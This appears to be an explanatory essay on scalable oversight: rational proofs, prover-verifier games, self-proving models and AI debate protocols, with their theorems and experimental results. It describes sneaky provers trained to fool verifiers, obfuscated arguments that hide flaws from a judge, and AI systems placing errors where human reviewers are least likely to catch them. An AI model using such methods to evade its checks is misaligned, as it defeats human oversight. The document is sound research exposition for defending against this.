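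A lazy prover can also estimate the answer. If it tests N random assignments and reports the share that pass, it loses on average at most 1/(4N) of the maximum payment. With 10,000 tests, that is at most £25 out of £1 million. The payment therefore gives the prover a strong incentive to report a good estimate but almost none to compute the exact share. The verifier hardly needs to pay for an estimate, because it could run the same tests itself.

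The verifier's errors matter just as much. Like the forecaster with the faulty rain gauge, the prover earns the most on average by predicting what the verifier will record. If the verifier always misjudges even one assignment, a wrong count can therefore become the prover's best report. Random errors have a similar effect. If 30% of the assignments of a 30-variable formula make it true, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the best report is about 430 above the true count.

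An error of 430 in 300 million is harmless to someone who wants a rough figure. But Azar and Micali also use the count to decide whether at least half of the assignments make the formula true, and misjudging a single assignment can flip that answer. Random errors that are equally likely in both directions can't flip it, because they pull the best report towards one half without moving it past.

Researchers therefore look for protocols in which every wrong answer costs the prover a noticeable amount. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) calls this loss the utility gap and treats it as the counterpart of completeness and soundness for paid provers. If the gap is large enough, an affordable increase in the payment can cover the cost of honest work on a single task.

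### Cheap wrong answers on many tasks

Campanelli and Gennaro (2015) found in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* that this remedy fails when a prover can choose how many tasks to take on. In their smaller version of the counting problem, the prover reports how many ones an n-bit string contains and the verifier looks at one random bit.

Suppose the string has 100 bits, reading a bit takes one step of work, and the verifier pays £1 minus the Brier penalty. If 30 of the bits are ones, an honest prover expects to earn 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = £0.79. A prover who writes "50" without reading anything gets £0.75 whatever the string, which is 4p less on a single task. But if writing "50" takes one step, this prover can answer 100 tasks in the time it takes to read one string, and earn £75. Even random guesses, which Campanelli and Gennaro use in their example, earn nearly two thirds of the maximum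 on average, so two guesses earn more than one honest answer.

Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises the bluffer's income in the same proportion. The verifier could instead subtract 75p from every payment, so that writing "50" earns nothing. The rule would still be proper, but provers would sometimes owe money and might have to leave a deposit. They could also still skip most of the work. A prover who read ten random bits would earn about 2p for ten steps, roughly five times as much per step as an honest prover, who would earn 4p for 100 steps.

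Campanelli and Gennaro's condition compares what a prover can earn from the same amount of work. Let R(x) and C(x) be the honest prover's expected payment and cost on task x, and let R̃ and C̃ be those of some other strategy. The protocol is *sequentially composable* if, whenever the other strategy can answer tasks x₁, …, xₖ for no more than the cost of one honest answer,

R̃(x₁) + … + R̃(xₖ) ≤ R(x) + ε.

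When every honest answer costs the same and earns the same, it is enough that

R̃/R ≤ C̃/C,

give or take a small allowance. In other words, a tenth of the work should earn at most about a tenth of the pay. Writing "50" earns 95% of the pay for 1% of the work. The condition applies to tasks drawn from a known distribution, because no protocol can stop a prover from having memorized the answer to one particular task.

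### Making pay proportional to work

In one protocol that meets the condition, the prover answers a batch of, say, 50 tasks, and the verifier redoes one of them at random and pays a fixed sum if the answers match. A prover who does ten tasks honestly and guesses the rest has about a 20% chance of being paid for 20% of the work. Pay matches work in this way only if guesses are almost never right. If the tasks were yes-or-no questions, guessing at random would raise the chance of payment to 60%.

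Campanelli and Gennaro wanted a verifier that never has to redo a whole task. In their protocol for a string of 128 bits, the prover announces the number of 1s in the string and in each half. The verifier checks that the two halves add up to the total, picks one at random and asks the prover to split it again. This continues until two bits remain, which the verifier reads. If the total is wrong but the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. The same is true at every split, so the verifier catches a wrong total with probability at least 1/128. If the verifier pays a fixed sum only when every check passes, a wrong total reduces the prover's expected payment by at least 1/128 of that sum. Under the Brier score, being off by one reduces the expected payment by only 1/16,384 of the maximum.

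However, a prover who can compute during the questioning can get most of the money with little work. It makes up plausible numbers until only 16 bits remain, then reads eight of them and reports that half correctly, leaving the whole error in the other half. It does the same at each later split. The verifier catches it only by picking the half with the error three times in a row, so the prover passes seven times in eight after reading at most 14 of the 128 bits.

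Campanelli and Gennaro rule this out by assuming that provers do all their computing before the questions start. They also assume that a prover who does part of the work on a task has at most a proportional chance of getting the right answer. They then prove that the protocol, repeated a fixed number of times, is composable for circuits that compute the fast Fourier transform.

*Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) extends the approach to a class of computations, and its protocol is most efficient for those that need little memory. The prover reports the state of the computation at its midpoint, the verifier picks a half at random, and they repeat this on the chosen half until the verifier can check a single step. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Again, a prover who computes during the questioning can be paid nearly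 every time after working out just one step.

A time limit on replies would stop such a prover in principle, but network delays may be longer than the time it needs to cheat. Campanelli and Gennaro also suggest making the prover commit in advance to every intermediate state with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that the verifier can check each reply against it. I think this is more practical, but it requires dropping the assumption that the prover is all-powerful, since an all-powerful prover could break the cryptography.

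### Proofs inside other proofs

A pipeline can also nest one task inside another. Suppose the verifier buys an answer from a prover and, to check it, buys the answer to a sub-question from the same prover. Even if each payment rule rewards honesty on its own, the prover might earn the most by lying about the sub-question if the lie leads to a larger payment for a wrong main answer.

Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) prove that the verifier can prevent this by shrinking the main payment until its maximum is half of what the prover loses by lying about the sub-question. This weakens the prover's incentive to answer the main question correctly. Suppose both payments run from 0 to 1 and a wrong answer to either question costs the prover 0.01. The verifier must then multiply the main payment by 0.005, so a wrong main answer costs only 0.00005. If this arrangement serves as the sub-question for a third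 task, a wrong answer to that task costs 0.00000025.

The theorem covers any fixed number of layers, but it assumes that the verifier calculates every payment correctly. Under the 2δ bound, errors that shift expected payments by more than about 0.00000013 could make a wrong answer to the third task worthwhile.

### Training a verifier against a prover

All of these protocols rely on a verifier programmed for a precisely defined problem. Nobody can write such a program for every task, so Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained the verifier as well. In their game, two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, are given a yes-or-no question. The prover sends the verifier a message and gets a higher reward the more confident the verifier is in "yes", even when the right answer is "no". The verifier is rewarded for answering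 correctly. For example, if the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, the prover can learn to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier can learn to check that spot.

Whether the players end up with a sound protocol depends on who chooses a strategy first and whether they see the question before choosing. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier will adapt to exploit any information they contain. If the verifier sees the question before choosing, it can adopt a rule that always gives the answer to that question. If both choose at the same time, before seeing the question, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

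Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question, every equilibrium of the game gives a complete and sound protocol, provided that the players' available strategies include one. The verifier has to allow for the prover's best reply to its strategy, so any weakness in that strategy counts against it.

However, training adjusts a neural network in small steps and may never reach such an equilibrium. Anil and colleagues trained verifiers on two small algorithmic tasks, then froze them and optimized the messages directly to deceive them. These verifiers stayed reliable, whereas verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

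Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one prover to play both a helpful role, which earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, which earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the prover against it.

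They replaced soundness with a weaker requirement, that the verifier should seldom accept wrong solutions found through a limited amount of optimization. To test this, they trained separate attackers with three different reward rules and counted the training steps each needed to find convincing wrong solutions. The attackers needed more steps over successive rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing scale, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

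These results measure how hard it is to find an exploitable error, which is useful to know when attackers have limited resources. They do not show that the errors are gone, since a longer or different attack might find them. A larger verifier was not always better, as one the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover of equal size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

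Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though the second result came from a pilot with design flaws. A prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions became hard to follow. The researchers call the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable a *legibility tax*.

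*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover in two. The researchers first train a solver to get the right answers. They then freeze it and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. In their experiments, the solutions became qualitatively easier to read without losing accuracy, but they have not yet measured the improvement with human readers at scale. Splitting the prover addresses the prover's accuracy, so it doesn't supply the soundness guarantee that a trained verifier lacks.

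A weak verifier may be able to learn more from a longer conversation. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) generalized the game to cover existing protocols and several new ones, including some with more than one prover. They tested these protocols on a code-validation task with language models and on a toy problem about whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels. In the classical test for showing that two graphs differ, the verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which it was, much like Bruno's test with the balls. A human designer can prove that this test is sound, but the proof doesn't automatically apply when the verifier is a neural network that has to learn what to ask and when to accept.

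### Keeping the verifier fixed

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. They start from a verifier algorithm already proved sound, and train a model to give an answer and then convince that verifier the answer is correct. A model is *β-self-proving* if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution.

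Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. The verifier can check that 53 divides both, but this doesn't prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor, since 1 also divides both. The model therefore also supplies two multipliers, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier will reject any wrong answer, regardless of who supplies it or how much computing power they have.

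In the experiments of Amit and colleagues, a model with 6.7 million parameters answered 98.8% of questions correctly but proved its answer on only 60.3%. When the training examples included intermediate steps of the calculation, the model answered 98.6% correctly and proved its answer on 96.7%. The verifier rejected right answers from the first model on about 38% of questions. This is a failure of completeness, which wastes the user's time or leaves them without a usable answer but never leads them to accept a wrong one. With a trained verifier, the imperfect component decides what to accept, so its errors can let wrong answers through.

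Amit and colleagues' verifier is therefore sound for every question and against every prover, but the model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average. The payment for counting also favours the right answer on every formula, though by a tiny amount. Sequential composability depends on a distribution of tasks and on assumptions about how much computation is required. Kirchner and colleagues' trained verifiers have a worst-case guarantee only at an ideal equilibrium, and the evidence for them is averages over test problems and particular attackers.

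The average guarantee can fail if the questions change. For example, a model trained on small numbers may prove few of its answers about large ones. The user would notice because the verifier would start rejecting answers, whereas a user who relied only on measured accuracy might not notice a similar drop.

Amit and colleagues also analysed two ways to train such models. In the first, the model learns to imitate records of successful proofs. In the second, it attempts proofs itself, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest starting with the first. They prove that imitation reaches a chosen success rate if, among other conditions, the model's chance of reproducing the recorded proofs is a concave function of its parameters. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the theorem is a weak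 guide to how much training they need, but the verifier stays sound even if training fails.

Many interactive proofs have a small soundness error s, the highest chance that a wrong answer passes. A β-self-proving model is then right at least β − s of the time. But s alone doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model is always wrong on some type of question, every accepted answer of that type is wrong.

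Amit and colleagues suggest generating a new answer when the verifier rejects one, but each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. If s, the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is 1% and the model is always wrong, a user who tries up to 100 times could have a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Requiring each answer to pass three independent runs of the check reduces s to one in a million, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer within 100 attempts is at most one in 10,000.

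A fixed verifier needs a precise definition of a right answer. Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that would take far too long to solve in practice. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to approximate answers and to questions with several right answers, but someone still has to specify which answers count as right and prove that the verifier enforces that specification. Nobody knows how to do this for questions such as whether a historical explanation is convincing or a medical recommendation is wise.

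## What debate theorems require of the judge and the debaters

Some questions, such as whether a contract protects a client, have no precisely defined right answer, so a person's judgment may be the only standard available. But nobody has time to weigh every clause of every contract an AI system drafts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to evaluate answers using limited human judgment. Two AI systems see the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and they learn by playing this game against each other many times.

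Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge never hears most of the possible arguments about either place. A debater who switches to another line concedes.

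The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting, but they also proved what debate could achieve under ideal conditions.

### What perfect play can settle

The proof replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Such a program can answer some questions alone. It can probably answer more if a debater gives it a solution to check, and still more if a second debater can reply. If both debaters play perfectly and have enough turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. Examples include finding the winner of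 a board game with a limited number of moves and counting a huge collection of objects.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Campanelli and Gennaro's protocol for counting ones is similar, but its verifier picks halves at random and may catch a wrong total only once in 128 attempts, whereas Bob catches Alice every time because he always picks a half with an error.

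To do this, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning argument. It also assumes that the judge follows the rules exactly and is always right about the last, simplest question.

Irving and colleagues discuss how each assumption might fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also lose track of a long debate even if each step is easy to check, or be unable to follow an argument that depends on concepts they don't have. The theorem covers only optimal play by the debaters, not play that is merely good. Training could also go in circles. Both debaters might learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so the first to lie again would win.

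### Limited debaters and random raters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, however long the argument is. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by redoing the work. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because every step is written down and the judge can check any of them.

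This version assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. People often disagree, so the main version of the protocol treats a judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen rater. For example, in a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, one step is to judge whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes, such as 75%.

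The debaters then draw the answer to that step at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability. If either debater chose honestly, the result is random and the other can't steer it. Bob may stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability. The judge then puts that question to many raters and rules for Alice if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

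Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small to notice, and these errors might add up over many steps. The theorem limits this by requiring the argument to be a *K-Lipschitz* computation, which means that changing the probability of every answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final verdict by at most Kε. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* compares two ways of combining answers from a population. If the verdict depends on the average answer, small errors have little effect and K is about 1. But if it depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 answers changes the verdict 43% of the time. If 1,000 steps in a chain all have to be right, the same chance of error in each step makes the chain fail 63% of the time.

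The larger K is, the more precisely the judge has to measure the raters' opinion. The protocol sets d = 150K, allows Alice's probability to differ from the sampled share by less than 1/(4d), and has the judge collect 192d² log 100 answers. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600 and one dispute takes about 19.9 million answers. With K = 10, it takes about 2 billion. The proof uses a loose inequality, and an ordinary normal approximation gives about 2 million for K = 1. A version of the theorem that the researchers checked with the Lean proof assistant uses different constants. The amount of human judgment is "constant" in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but by the paper's formula with K = 1, it is less than one answer per step only if the argument has more than about 20 million steps.

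All this sampling gives the honest side only a modest advantage. The theorem covers computations that reach the right verdict more than two thirds of the time when run on real human answers. Under the protocol, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least three debates in five, and a dishonest Alice wins at most two in five. The second figure is the sum of several ways for a false claim to survive:

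| Source of error | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| The computation itself reaches the wrong verdict | 1/3 |
| Alice shades her probabilities without Bob noticing | 1/150 |
| Bob misses a large lie, or the raters' sample fails to confirm it | 1/25 |
| Bob stops the debate over a probability that was nearly right | 1/50 |

Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would make the verdict 99% reliable.

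The honest debaters also have to predict the raters' answers very accurately. With K = 1, an honest Alice's estimate of the share of raters who would say yes has to be within 1/1,200 of the true share at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much ability, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. After training, the protocol uses no human answers. The user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so a step that both debaters misjudge goes unchallenged.

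### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out every step of her argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters can instead divide the question into subclaims and expand only the disputed one, as in the debate about primes, but then Bob has to know which subclaim is false.

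In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters could often keep a flaw from being found by constructing *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that such an argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her ten subclaims must be false. To find out which one, they would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this size.

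Bob can only guess which subclaim is false, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range of the subclaim he picked into ten, and after six rounds the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a million. Alice doesn't need to know where her own lie is. The judge cannot let Bob win just for saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

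In this case, lying is much easier than refuting the lie, and a perfect judge would not help because the debate almost never reaches the false step.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, only require Bob to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

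Alice, the prover, answers the original question, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims. Bob then gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and checks whether it would make the current claim true. If such draws would make the claim true more often than Bob's earlier estimate implied, his own probabilities show that the estimate was too low. On average, Alice earns money if she named the direction of his error correctly and loses money if she named the wrong one. She then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

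In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each range. If Alice picks a range and says that Bob's 90% for "no factor here" is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities leave out, and in an obfuscated argument she can't locate the flaw either.

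The rest of Alice's reward comes from the opening step, where she is rewarded if an answer drawn from Bob's first estimate matches her own. An honest Alice can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of division and ρ measures how delicate her argument is. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average total to at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance η, so wrong answers lower her reward on average.

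### Why only completeness needs stability

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, at every division, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The 2025 version mistakenly defined this condition with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim.

Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on all of 100 subclaims. Bob, who is dishonest, says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent with one another, and each is off by only one percentage point, although he is completely wrong about the main claim. Whichever subclaim Alice pursues, she can gain only 0.01 from his error. If she divides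 that subclaim into 100 more, he can shrink the error to 0.0001.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds did. To keep denying the claim, Bob has to doubt at least a quarter of the supporting studies. At least one of his estimates is then off by 0.25 or more, and an honest Alice can pick that study. This argument has ρ = 4, so Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round, so Alice can recover her earlier losses when the judge or Bob's own estimates contradict him.

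Stability therefore protects an honest Alice from Bob's evasions. An honest Bob facing a false claim doesn't need it, because he only has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, and he can do that even if her argument is unstable. Without stability, the protocol remains sound but loses completeness, so it rejects some true claims. Mathematical proofs are an important example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and debate only the rest.

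The soundness theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists for each strategy Alice might adopt, but the procedure that defines him requires the correct answers, so training would have to find him instead. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still lie consistently about a few of them.

The bound on Bob's size is also discouraging. It grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per division, and η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the reward to favour honesty. The computation required therefore grows like ρ^(2d), compared with q^d for checking every branch of the argument. By this bound, the protocol needs less computation for deep arguments only if q is greater than ρ². With ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims, which makes the factor 2^(3q) larger than 10¹⁵.

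### Sampling the subclaims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, the judge decides whether the last subclaim picked is true, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

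Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers are sound and support it, and she says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are bad, and have at least about a 26% chance of choosing a lie. If Alice had named only 50 supporting papers, a single lie could make a false claim look true, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The rules let him reject such an argument outright.

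For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of lies large enough to reverse the conclusion must weigh at least 1 in total, and Bob minimizes the sum of all the weights. This minimum sum is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, for the 66 papers, 50 for the 50 papers, and q when a claim needs all q of its subclaims. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he finds a lie with probability at least 1 divided by this sum. Li and colleagues show that the sum measures the same thing as the stability condition in prover–estimator debate.

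If the sum never exceeds ρ, one run of the protocol with d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d), and about ρ^d log n runs catch it almost certainly, where n is the length of the question. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. Each run uses one human judgment, while checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim were divided into 99 subclaims.

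The guarantee is also stronger than in prover–estimator debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, so each debater does best by following the protocol whatever the other does, like Anna bidding in the second-price auction. Soundness holds for every question separately, so Alice can't save her lies for a few important ones. The protocol still requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and to find a stable enough argument.

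Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions and has no other information about how the judge decides. Suppose every division of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every branch ends in a different question. For any plan that asks m questions, some set of changed answers reverses the conclusion, and the plan has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking any of the questions whose answers changed. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. In the example, 99% reliability requires at least 1,004 questions, so the 4,700 runs are within a factor of five of the minimum.

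All of these protocols also need a second debater able and willing to challenge the first. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and develops proofs that use a single prover but still allow questions to a human judge. One of its conditions, which resembles stability, is that the verdict must not change when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong.

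### Random mistakes by the judge

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the judge is always right about the final question. Suppose instead that each rater has an independent 1% chance of a mistake. An honest Alice has to win all of about 4,700 runs, because a single loss would mark her as dishonest. With one rater per run, she has practically no chance of doing so. If seven raters vote on each final question, the majority is wrong about three times in ten million, and her chance of losing at least one run falls to about 0.16%. This raises the total to about 33,000 judgments, and a dishonest Alice is still almost as likely to be caught as before.

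Taking the majority of repeated judgments corrects random mistakes but amplifies a misconception that most raters share. If 30% of people would misjudge a question, a majority of 25 independent raters gets it wrong less than 2% of the time. If 60% of people share a misconception about it, a majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

### When raters share a mistake

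A debate protocol does not correct a mistake that most raters would make. Its theorems compare the verdict with the result of a computation that uses the judge's own answers, so the "right" answer in the theorem contains the same mistake. A debater therefore does best by predicting what the raters will say, even when they are wrong.

One systematic mistake by raters can be enough to defeat an honest debater. Suppose Alice's claim and all her subclaims are true, but raters would wrongly rule against her on one of the billions of final questions her argument could lead to. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a dishonest Bob can choose subclaims instead of picking them at random, so if he knows about the mistake, he can lead every run to that question and win every time.

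Stability limits the damage if the mistakes are scattered at random. If each final question has at most a δ chance of being one that raters misjudge, applying the stability condition at each level shows that the overall conclusion after d rounds has at most a ρ^d δ chance of being wrong. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, mistakes on one question in 10,000 could make about 10% of conclusions wrong. The Lipschitz condition gives a similar guarantee for doubly-efficient debate. If the raters' probability of saying yes is off by at most ε on every question, the final verdict shifts by at most Kε. This guarantee allows for a slight bias on every question, but it doesn't apply if nearly all raters are wrong about a few questions.

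Mistakes in judging are unlikely to be random, because Alice decides how to divide the question and can look for a division that ends in questions people misjudge in her favour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A post about the paper says that debate lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. For instance, if the 66 papers in Alice's argument all relied on the same faulty data, each might look sound to a rater, but counting them would greatly overstate the support for her claim.

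People's mistakes are often systematic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people oversee models more capable than themselves. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who answers some subset of questions wrongly.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates the debate protocol from the underlying computation M, which determines when to consult people, how to train them and whether to show them counterarguments. The debate theorems can show at most that the debaters deliver M(H), where H is the human answers. Someone still has to show that M(H) is safe. M can handle random mistakes by asking enough people, but it also has to give safe results when H is systematically wrong in places that nobody has identified. The post discusses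 ways to strengthen a debate protocol against these systematic errors, which it describes as a partial remedy.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched one for a system trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They argue that training has made the system good at debate, that a system good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

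The debate theorems support the second step only if the judge and the arguments meet the theorems' conditions. Experiments have to show that training found a near-ideal strategy and that the human or model judges are accurate enough. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving report that the UK AI Security Institute, which produced the sketch, identifies systematic human error as a weak point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the sketch still has many other gaps.

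How much error a setting can tolerate depends on whether the system can control where its errors fall. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day and gets about 99% of them right. The hundred or so wrong answers may be acceptable if they are spread at random over routine work that someone else will test, but may not be if the system has learned to give them where a mistake would do the most harm. An average guarantee, like the one for prover–estimator debate, allows either case. Li and colleagues' guarantee for each question would rule out the second, provided that raters judge the final questions correctly.

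## How well model judges decide debates in experiments

Most experiments that could support a safety case for debate use a language model as the judge, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. The debates are usually short exchanges about a whole answer. Few narrow the argument to a single disputed step, as the theorems require, so the experiments test the general idea of debate more than the protocols the theorems cover.

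### Hidden text and early results

In the first successful experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges of such debates did better than judges in *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Another 2024 study led by Kenton gave weak judges mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden, and found smaller gains. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is easier than exposing a flaw in an argument the judge can already see.

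Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate, again with the text hidden from the judge.

Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat, because in many experiments the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

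### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding nothing and not requiring any model to defend an answer it considered wrong. One model, the proposer, answered a question. A second copy of it, the critic, read the answer and chose whether to agree. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, and in a third condition the judge saw only the answer.

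The May 2026 paper covers programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

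| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Questions | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 119 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 975 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
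| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 988 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
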